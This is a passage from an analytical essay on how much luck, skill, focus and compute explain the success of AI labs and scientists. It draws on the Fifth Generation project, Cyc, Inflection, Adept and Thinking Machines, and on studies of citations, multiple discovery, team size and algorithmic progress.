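Hindsight makes the error worse because, as Gwern's *Timing Technology* points out, it makes a success look inevitable and its failed predecessors look silly. Google's founders tried to sell it to several rivals and took about four years to find a way of making money, but its better search engine now makes its success seem certain.

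### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, simple chips and then much denser chips. The fifth was supposed to reason. People would talk to the machines in ordinary language and get answers drawn from large stores of knowledge.

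The planners chose logic programming to connect the hardware with these abilities. In a logic program, people write facts and rules, such as "Ann is Bob's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and the computer works out what follows. Each step of deduction is one logical inference, and good machines of the time performed up to about 100,000 a second. The planners wanted between 100 million and a billion, from about a thousand processors working in parallel.

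Few research projects have been more focused. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo called ICOT, where the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, gathered about 40 researchers, nearly all under 35, from competing electronics companies and public laboratories. The staff later grew to around 100. In June 1992, as the project was ending, Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that it had spent more than $400 million and missed many of its goals.

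ICOT did build most of the hardware it had promised. Its engineers designed five parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and wrote an operating system for them in a logic language. One of its programs settled some open questions in algebra. The American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe evaluated the project in 1993 and were impressed by the work on parallel machines. But they found that ICOT had mostly dropped or downgraded its early plans for understanding language and images, and for learning. Feigenbaum was not hostile to the project, and had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans that it might put Japan ahead. Japanese companies used little of the technology.

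The programming language was part of the trouble. ICOT started from Prolog, in which a program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. This automatic search is useful for reasoning but hard to divide among hundreds of processors, so ICOT's researchers switched to a language in which a program commits to one rule and never goes back. The new language suited the machines well, but programmers had to write the search themselves, so it had lost much of what made logic programming attractive for AI.

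Ordinary computers also improved too quickly for special designs to stay ahead. Makers of standard processors sold them in huge numbers and could afford to redesign them constantly. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 to 24 months, a special design that starts ten times faster loses its lead in five to seven years. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes the same thing happening in the United States. Companies such as Symbolics sold workstations built for AI programs, but general-purpose ones from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and overtook them. Since the same thing happened to several companies in two countries, bad luck at ICOT is an unlikely explanation.

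A shortage of money doesn't explain the failure well either. The government spent less than the planners first hoped, but ICOT still reached the lower end of its speed target. A follow-up project rewrote the software for ordinary computers, and the ministry's next big programme included neural networks. ICOT was right that AI would need many processors working in parallel, but it expected them to apply rules that people had written. Twenty years later, AlexNet used parallel chips to learn from examples.

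### Cyc

American computer companies, alarmed by the Japanese plan, set up a joint research company in Texas. Douglas Lenat started work there in 1984 on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in everyday knowledge.

Lenat had good reasons. Expert systems, programs that follow rules collected from specialists, were popular at the time but failed badly outside their narrow subjects. In one of his examples, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty old car had measles. Lenat had also written programs that discovered mathematical ideas on their own, but they ran out of new ones. He concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more. His staff would enter that knowledge by hand until Cyc could read and learn by itself, which he expected around the mid-1990s.

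The staff wrote each statement, such as "people stop buying things once they have died", in a formal language. They grouped statements by context so that Cyc could store both "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire". Specialised reasoning programs then combined the statements to answer questions.

Work on Cyc went on for about four decades, first at the joint company in Texas and then at a separate one, Cycorp. In a long 2025 obituary of the project, Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 a statement. If a statement is equivalent to ten words of English, the collection comes to about 300 million words, about a thousandth of the text that GPT-3 learned from.

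Cyc found some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn doctors' research questions into searches of patient records. But Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who visited in 1994 with a list of simple questions, found large gaps in its knowledge base. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos later called the project a catastrophic failure.

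Cyc's defenders judge it by a different standard. Senator calls it perhaps the most significant effort of that period to write knowledge down formally, a benefit he thinks people often overlook. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models would be more trustworthy if combined with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning. That may be true, but it is a much smaller claim than Lenat's original one. Outsiders have also had trouble checking how good Cyc was. In 2015 Marcus and Ernest Davis, who were broadly sympathetic to its aims, complained that hardly anyone had published a systematic evaluation of it.

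Cyc had the clear vision, determined leader and decades of steady work that admirers of focus recommend. It never had much money, but it outlived most AI companies of the 1980s. Its research still fell short of its main goal.

### Inflection, Adept and Thinking Machines

Three recent start-ups had better-known founders and much more money.

| | Inflection | Adept | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
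| Started | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Aim | A personal assistant for everyone | Agents that use a computer as people do | Models that customers can adapt |
| Money raised | $1.3 billion in its main round | Over $400 million | About $2 billion in its first round |
| Who left | Almost all staff, for Microsoft | Five co-founders, for Amazon | About a third of the team |
| What followed | Turned to business customers | Gave up its plan for general models | First large model; now raising more |

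Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. In March 2024, nine months after Inflection's main funding round, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues left for Microsoft. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* noted that even 22,000 H100 chips had not saved the company.

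Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal, and its evidence suggests that Inflection's research was not the reason it failed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found Pi broadly comparable to many rivals in general ability and accuracy. Microsoft told the regulator the same about Inflection's latest model. Microsoft wanted to show that Inflection was a weak competitor, so it had little reason to overstate the model's quality.

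Too few people used Pi. Inflection said it had "millions of people a week", but in February 2024 it ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits, and its traffic was barely growing while many rivals' traffic grew quickly. The CMA also thought rivals could easily copy Pi's features if customers came to value them. Microsoft argued that subscriptions from so few users would not have paid for future models. Mascarenhas and Holmes report in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup’s Investors* that the company still told its investors they would get all their money back.

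Adept was right early about agents, which all the leading labs were selling by the end of 2026. David Luan wanted a model that could look at a screen, click and type, because a program has no other way to operate most software. Adept showed a first version in September 2022, and in early 2024 Luan told the Latent Space podcast that the company couldn't take on any more new customers that quarter. Three months later he was leaving for Amazon. Adept explained that its original plan would have required "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024).

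That was mainly a failure to fund the research, but Luan's argument that focusing on agents made Adept safer also had a weak point, because Adept still needed general models of its own to build the agents on. He had said on the podcast that companies selling only general models would suffer as Meta gave good ones away. The work continued at Amazon, where Luan's team released an agent called Nova Act. He said it had topped research leaderboards, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. But Amazon's money didn't keep the team together. By the time Luan left in February 2026, four of the five co-founders who had joined Amazon were gone, according to GeekWire.

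Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab with a team that included the researcher Andrew Tulloch. Meta eventually hired Tulloch away, and in January 2026 three more members of the founding team returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest several causes, including higher pay elsewhere, a shortage of chips and doubts about what the company would sell. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff thought money was the main reason.

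In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the first large model it had trained from scratch. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time, and 45 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training it took about three times as much compute as training DeepSeek's V3. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available and offered it as a good base for customers to adapt.

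Investors are still interested in Thinking Machines. In November, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, although a third of the team had left. It is too early to call the company a failure, but it hasn't reached the frontier.

These companies also change what we can conclude from Anthropic's success. Anthropic's founders had a record that an observer could have spotted in 2021, but so did the founders of Inflection, Adept and Thinking Machines. Of the four, one became a leading lab. That is far better than the odds for an ordinary start-up, so the founders' skill still matters a good deal, but it did not guarantee success.

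Anthropic also started when it cost less to enter the field, and its first funding round would have covered many training runs like GPT-3's. By November 2025, a training run for a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. At $200 million per run, the first $2 billion Murati raised would have paid for ten runs, with nothing left for salaries or experiments.

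### The Bitter Lesson

Suppose a lab has ten units of compute and ten possible directions, only one of which works, and each unit spent on that direction yields one success. If the lab spreads its compute evenly, it gets one success. If it puts everything into a direction picked at random, it has a one in ten chance of getting ten successes and otherwise gets none, so the average is still one. Focus alone makes the result less certain without raising the average. But if the lab can pick the right direction half the time, concentrating its compute raises the average to five.

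Focus can also help a lab that doesn't know whether its direction is good, when a result appears only in a large run, as with GPT-3. In other cases, anyone who credits a success to focus needs to explain how the lab could have known.

The best-known explanation for AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, a March 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers had spent decades building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more compute always overtook those programs, because compute kept getting cheaper. He singled out search, which tries many possibilities, and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

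Cyc is an almost perfect example of what to avoid according to the lesson. The Fifth Generation is a less clear example, because ICOT wanted enormous amounts of compute but planned to use it to run hand-written rules.

The essay appeared a month after GPT-2, which was early enough to encourage OpenAI's bet on GPT-3, but decades too late to help Fuchi and Lenat. Some of the evidence was already available in their time. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had argued in 1976 that AI needed far more raw computing power. In 1983 a chess machine called Belle played at master level, mainly by examining more than 100,000 positions a second.

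Speech recognition was the closest parallel to Cyc. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of English and instead used a huge body of text to calculate how likely one word was to follow another. According to *Between the Booms*, much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case. By 1984, the year Cyc began, the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. But the approach still looked unpromising, because a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

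AI researchers could also miss the result because IBM didn't regard it as AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces much of modern speech recognition to statisticians, electrical engineers and others outside the field. Still, by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language research. The Fifth Generation's planners understandably missed this in 1982, and their project ended on schedule. Lenat had the evidence within eight years of starting Cyc, but he kept to his plan for three more decades.

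Even someone who had accepted the lesson in 1984 would have struggled to use it, because it concerns the long run and gives no dates. A believer in neural networks would have had to wait until 2012 for a decisive win. *Timing Technology* finds the same problem with the MIT Media Lab's predictions in the 1980s. Many were right about what people would eventually want, including pocket computers, but wrong about when, and other people made the money from those ideas.

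Sutton's list of examples also suffers from survivorship bias. It leaves out projects that relied on compute and very little human knowledge but achieved little. In the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, but the field faded. Thinking Machines, an earlier company unrelated to Murati's, built famous parallel computers but went bankrupt in 1994. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, succeeded partly because its designers built in some knowledge of geometry.

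The lesson is even less help in choosing between labs that all believe it. Gizmodo's *Inflection AI Is Still Here* reports that Suleyman said in 2023 that "we're just at the very beginning of this scaling curve". He was as committed to scaling as OpenAI was, and he may well have been right about it.

OpenAI had better grounds for its bet than a general lesson, because it could test the idea on small models before paying for GPT-3. Luan says he and his colleagues had conviction, but that the direction became clear only once they started seeing results. Lenat couldn't test his plan this way, because Cyc was supposed to start learning for itself only after it had enough knowledge. Every disappointing result could therefore mean that it needed more statements.

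ICOT did have a target for inferences per second, and reached the lower end of it. But inferences per second measure only the speed of the machines, not whether logic is a good way to understand language. Stanley and Lehman's warning about ambitious goals applies well here, because faster machines brought the project no closer to a computer that people could talk to.

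## Luck and skill in large samples of scientists and teams

The Fifth Generation and Cyc help correct the bias in stories about winners, but people remember them because they failed so visibly. Statistical studies of science partly avoid this selection problem by counting every paper in a database, including those that nobody remembers. These studies can estimate how much of the difference between results comes from the people who produced them, though they can't explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google did.

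### A scientist's best paper

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by how many later papers cited it within ten years. They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any position in the sequence of that person's papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they write each year fully explains this.

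The finding sounds like the lottery model with one ticket per paper, but it concerns only the order of papers within a career. The team also tested a model in which all physicists draw from the same pool of luck and differ only in how many papers they write. That model could not explain why some physicists did consistently better than others who wrote just as many. The team therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q:

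citations = Q × p

Here p is a project's luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same range of values for everyone. A scientist's Q stays the same throughout their career. A scientist with a Q of 10 gets 200 citations from a project with a p of 20, and the team estimates that a p that high comes up about once in 60 papers. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 needs a p of 167 to get 200 citations, which comes up roughly once in 150,000 papers.

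Writing more papers is a poor substitute for a high Q. In the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers for the best one to have an expected 30 citations, and another 100 papers would add only 7. With a Q of 10, the best of the first 100 papers gets about 250 citations, and another 100 papers add just over 50. Doubling the number of papers doubles the expected number of successes, but in both cases it raises the citations of the best paper by only about a fifth.

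Q is also fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers, and in 95 per cent of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations or number of papers.

But a stable Q doesn't necessarily reflect talent. The team found no simple explanation for the differences in Q and accepts that education, a scientist's institution or the size of the field may contribute. The success rate aᵢ in the lottery formula may also reflect things other than talent. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early, which introduces some survivorship bias.

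A rival to the Q model allows a person's ability to rise for a while and then fall back. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that it reproduces the Q model's predictions about differences between scientists equally well. If this model is right, several successes close together may reflect a good period rather than a lasting advantage.

### How much of success is luck

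Taking logarithms turns the product of Q and p into a sum, so the variation in citations can be split into a part from Q and a part from p. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, used this split to calculate luck's share in 28 kinds of career, from film directing to geology. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation between individual papers, with a share of 0.517 in theoretical computer science, 0.523 in engineering and 0.555 in astronomy. The figures for films, music and books were similar.

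The estimate of luck's share depends heavily on the sample. The 2016 figures for physicists imply a share of about 82 per cent. Those physicists had all survived two decades of competition for jobs, so they probably differed less in Q than scientists in general, and luck would therefore explain more of the variation among them.

Averaging several results also reduces luck's share, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The table applies both estimates to such averages, measured in logarithms.

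| Number of results | Luck's share, theoretical computer science | Luck's share, physicists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% |

Most AI labs owe their reputation to a few results, so they belong near the top of the table. The calculation also assumes that results are independent, but GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all followed from one decision.

The main criticism is that citations can lead to more citations, regardless of talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) describes a simulation in which all scientists are equally talented. They copy many of their references from other papers, and are more likely to copy a reference to a scientist who is already well cited. Simkin gave 1,000 scientists 25 papers each and looked at the 25 most cited papers. If citations were purely random, the chance that any of the scientists would have three of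 those papers would be 0.2 per cent. With copying, it happened in more than half of the simulations.

Simkin also argues that the 2016 team miscalculated one of the curves for its pure-luck model. With the correction, the Q model still fits better, but by less. Simkin concedes that citations can't be entirely random. Of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, 27 per cent were among the most cited 1 per cent of mathematicians.

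AI labs can benefit from the same feedback, as Anthropic's founders did when they raised money after GPT-3. A lab's next success may then result as much from its first success as from lasting skill, and we couldn't distinguish the two explanations from its record of wins alone.

### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases of people independently making the same breakthrough. This would seldom happen if breakthroughs depended mainly on rare individuals. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded from such cases that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that this idea had itself been rediscovered by lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

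Merton had gone further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiple, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On his view, the discoveries that need special explanation are those made by only one person. Some may appear unique only because everyone else stopped working on them after reading the first paper.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a Poisson distribution to show how chance could produce multiple discoveries without making any of them inevitable. Suppose many researchers work independently on many problems, and each attempt has a small chance of success. Then

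chance that exactly k people make a discovery = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

where μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. If μ is 1, nobody makes 37 per cent of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37 per cent, and two or more people make the remaining 26 per cent. Of the discoveries that somebody makes, 42 per cent are therefore multiple. A historian who saw only those would find a great deal of duplication and might conclude that progress was inevitable, although more than a third of the possible discoveries never happened. In a later book, Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or limiting it.

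Lists of famous cases can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers went looking for it. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a better source, the Protein Data Bank. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein nearly always submit it there, usually in confidence before they publish, so the researchers Hill and Stein could see when separate teams had been working on closely related proteins. They found multiple discovery in only 2.9 per cent of cases, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.06 in the Poisson model.

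Problems evidently differ in how many people they attract. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found more cases with many discoverers than a single Poisson distribution predicts. Chance could still explain this, because the combined distribution has a long tail if μ is high for a few popular problems and low for the rest. Papers that displace the same earlier work may also have made different discoveries.

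The value of μ matters a good deal for the dispute about closing labs. If μ is 3, meaning that three groups on average would make a discovery within some period, the chance that nobody makes it is 5 per cent. Closing labs that supply a third of those successes raises that chance to only 14 per cent. Reasoning models probably had a high μ after OpenAI released o1, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods in the same week. AlexNet also had close rivals. AlphaFold 2 seems to have had a low μ, because the runner-up in the 2020 contest was far behind.

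### How long conjectures stay open

Much of the evidence that conjectures have a constant yearly chance of being solved comes from Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They found dates for 144 conjectures on a Wikipedia list; mathematicians had settled 60 of them. The waiting times fitted a constant chance of about 1 per cent a year. On this model, the average wait is about 100 years, and a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be settled next year as one proposed yesterday.

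Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar analysis by the research group AI Impacts. The data again closely fit a constant chance of resolution, but the chance was about 0.6 per cent a year, with half of the conjectures still open after 117 years.

Many independent attempts, each with a small probability of success, would give a problem a constant chance of being solved, however old it was. If knowledge about the problem steadily accumulated until somebody could solve it, the chance should rise with the problem's age. But Hisano and Sornette say only that they can't reject the constant-chance model, and three other distributions fitted almost as well. The number of mathematicians also grew during the period, which makes the underlying pattern hard to see. Wikipedia's list probably misses many conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few decades,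 because a problem usually has to remain unsolved for a long time to become famous.

Differences in difficulty could also hide progress. If every conjecture becomes easier with time but mathematicians solve the easiest ones first, the conjectures that remain are harder on average. The two effects can cancel out, so the yearly rate looks constant.

The bigger problem for the argument about labs is that the expected wait in the lottery formula depends only on the sum of aᵢnᵢ over all labs, not on how much each lab contributes. A thousand equally able mathematicians could produce the same wait as one genius and 999 who never solve anything. The conjecture data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether skill decides who succeeds.

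The yearly chance can also change when the tools change. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro twice needed only one attempt to solve a problem that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on.

### Do small teams make bigger breaks?

People who favour small labs often cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a study that Nature published in 2019. It covered more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. To measure whether a paper replaced earlier work or extended it, the team used the disruption index:

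D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a paper has one reference. Six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. D is then (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

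An important paper can get a low score. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for creating a new state of matter that theorists had predicted long before. Later papers nearly always cite his team's article together with its predecessors, so it scores as a development of earlier work. GPT-3 might get a low score for the same reason, since it was a very large version of a known design.

Wu and colleagues found that larger teams wrote steadily less disruptive papers. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5 per cent of papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Most of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. But small teams that acknowledged funding from large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so small size alone was apparently not enough to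 make a team more disruptive.

*Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (Lin and Wu, 2023) tested the result without the index, by counting papers whose titles introduced a new scientific concept. Teams of two did this most often, and the rate fell for larger teams. But the correlation with team size was only −0.002, so team size hardly helps to predict whether a paper will introduce a concept.

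### Longer reference lists

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie traced most of the small-team advantage to a flaw in the index. Larger teams cite more references, and each added reference tends to lower D. In the toy example, suppose the paper had also cited a second, popular work. One of the six papers that had cited only the original paper also cites the popular work, as do ten papers that cite neither the original paper nor its first reference. F falls to 5, B rises to 3 and R rises to 12, so D drops from 0.4 to 0.1, although the original paper's findings are the same.

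Huang and Xie calculate a score against each reference separately and average the results. In the example, the score against the first reference stays at 0.4 and the score against the second is (7 − 1) ÷ 18, or 0.33. The average is 0.37, so the extra reference lowers the score only slightly.

Across 47 million papers, this new measure averages 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The old index's trend with team size also reversed when the researchers randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until they had as few as single-author papers.

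Huang and Xie tested whether their measure could identify papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen award-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Recognised papers | Number | AUC, old index | AUC, new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
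| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Science magazine's breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The Turing Award comparison includes very few papers, but the Test of Time awards cover many more and show the same pattern. The old index does especially badly on Science magazine's choices, which it usually ranks below ordinary papers.

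The test may overstate how well the new measure works, however, because prizewinning papers get many citations and citations raise the score. Suppose two papers have one reference each, a fifth of the papers citing either one also cite its reference, and 100 other papers cite only the reference. If the first paper has 10 citations, it scores (8 − 2) ÷ 110, or 0.05. If the second has 1,000, it scores (800 − 200) ÷ 1,100, or 0.55, even though the same share of citing papers omit the reference. Larger teams also tend to get more citations, so part of their higher score may reflect popularity rather than disruption.

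Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people makes a paper more disruptive. Larger teams may have better equipment or choose different topics. Their measure still tends to rise with the length of the reference list. They also left out papers that nobody had cited, which removed 39 per cent of single-author papers but only about 15 per cent of those by ten or more people.

Flaws in citation records also weaken the evidence on both sides. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move the old disruptiveness index from −1 to 1. The index can also hide a simultaneous discovery completely, because if one of the two papers cites the other, later authors who cite both appear to be extending earlier work.

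### From authors to labs

Neither result transfers easily to AI labs, because the number of authors on a paper doesn't measure the size of the organisation behind it. A team of eight at Google and an eight-person start-up would count as the same size in both studies. Shazeer was the only author of his comparison of eight transformer layers, but he ran it on a cluster of Google's chips. The main AlphaFold 2 paper had 34 authors, and they belonged to a company with access to Alphabet's money.

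Author lists reveal even less about focus. A paper with 30 authors could be a lab's only project or one of a hundred, and its authors may have spent most of their time on something else. To compare focused and unfocused labs, a researcher would need to know how each lab divided its people and compute among projects, including those it abandoned.

The samples also fit modern AI poorly. Huang and Xie excluded papers published after 2019 because they had had too little time to collect citations, so the study period includes AlexNet and the transformer but not GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2. Wu and colleagues found that computing and engineering were the only consistent exceptions to their pattern, possibly because researchers in those fields often publish at conferences, while the study's main database covered journals. Citation measures also miss results that labs keep secret.

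Wu and colleagues found that successful work by small teams often became the basis for later successes by large ones, which does match the history of language models. A small team developed the transformer, and much larger teams built GPT-3 and Gemini on it.

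## How far compute and the choice of experiments explain a lab's results

Citation records don't show how much compute a team had or how well it chose its experiments. Researchers who study language models have better evidence, because they can estimate the compute used for each model and compare the models on the same test.

### Secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers have methods that rivals lack or simply train bigger models. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from, then fitted the equation

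log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing. Ten times as much compute multiplies that ratio by 2.2, so a model that gets half the questions right would get 69 per cent right. The period term stands for progress that all developers share, and the developer term stands for what is particular to each developer, its "secret sauce". The remainder is the difference in performance between models with the same developer, period and compute.

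| Share of the differences in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from ten major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Progress shared by all developers | 3% | 5% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Individual model | 47% | 36% |

Developers differ, so the lottery model's assumption that everyone's experiments are equally good is wrong. But differences between models from the same developer matter about two and a half times as much. Among the major developers, a model near the bottom of the range would need 41 times more compute to match a model near the top. Some of that gap must be luck, and the rest comes from deliberate choices, such as training a model for a speciality that MMLU-Pro doesn't test, and from methods that a developer improved during the period.

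Compute matters most at the frontier. The best model in the early part of the sample was Meta's Llama 2. The best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used roughly 5,000 times as much compute, while shared progress made models only 7.5 times more efficient over the same period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute, and conclude that a company is unlikely to keep a lead unless it has better access to compute than its rivals.

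That conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the team used an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the equation attributes a gain of 2.9 in log-odds to compute, then subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute predicts. OpenAI may have used the compute badly, or the estimate may be much too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the gain from compute would fall to 2.1. The team repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute dominated, but this version omits several of the leading models whose success needs explaining.

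The estimates for single developers are even less reliable. In the full sample, the coefficients imply that Meta got twice as much out of its compute as DeepSeek, but among the major developers' larger models, they imply that DeepSeek got about seven times as much as Meta. The second result fits V3's record for efficiency much better. The developer term also includes the effect of anything that raises scores for a given amount of compute, such as training on a stronger model's outputs, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is good at making discoveries.

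Even accurate figures wouldn't fully separate compute from skill, because good results attract money. Microsoft's investment after GPT-2 paid for the compute behind GPT-3. In an equation like this one, the gain would appear as an effect of compute, although OpenAI's earlier choices had helped win the investment.

### Two discoveries that account for most of the gains

An earlier study estimated that developers needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to train a language model to the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries were responsible.

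Researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with an older method, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9.

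The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the target got harder, from 7.9 times for a fairly high prediction error to 29 times for a lower one. If the trend continues up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the early transformer alone has an advantage of 352 times. DeepMind's Chinchilla finding, that developers should train smaller models on more text, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else the team counted adds a factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400, and the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 per cent of that, measured in logarithms.

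This is a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. The team also didn't test improvements in training data, and its account stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The account also leaves most of a factor of seven unexplained. But the transformer and Chinchilla kept the majority share when the team varied the most uncertain part of the trend by 25 per cent in either direction.

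If so much progress comes from so few discoveries, luck has more influence on a lab's record. Suppose a lab runs a fifth of the world's experiments and every experiment is equally good. It would make about 20 out of 100 discoveries, and rarely fewer than 12. But if there were only two discoveries, it would have a 64 per cent chance of missing both. A large lab that missed the last great discovery may therefore have been no worse than the lab that made it. Google and DeepMind made both of the actual discoveries, so this evidence contradicts the claim that large labs trail smaller ones in making discoveries.

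Compute also matters more because the benefits of some training methods grow with it. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times more efficient in one of 10²⁵. A lab with only enough compute for the smaller run would see a gain that hardly seems worth the effort. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even harm small models and help large ones, in which case a small lab would discard them after a sensible test.

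Good experimental design can partly make up for limited compute. The team saw the transformer's advantage growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters because it compared several sizes. A small lab that looks for such trends can catch some discoveries that a single small test would miss.

### How little compute Claude needed

Jared Kaplan, whose curve guided the GPT-3 project, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms rather than more compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and less than three times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model two years earlier. These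 Claude models are far better than Llama 3.1, so most of the difference must come from how Anthropic trained them.

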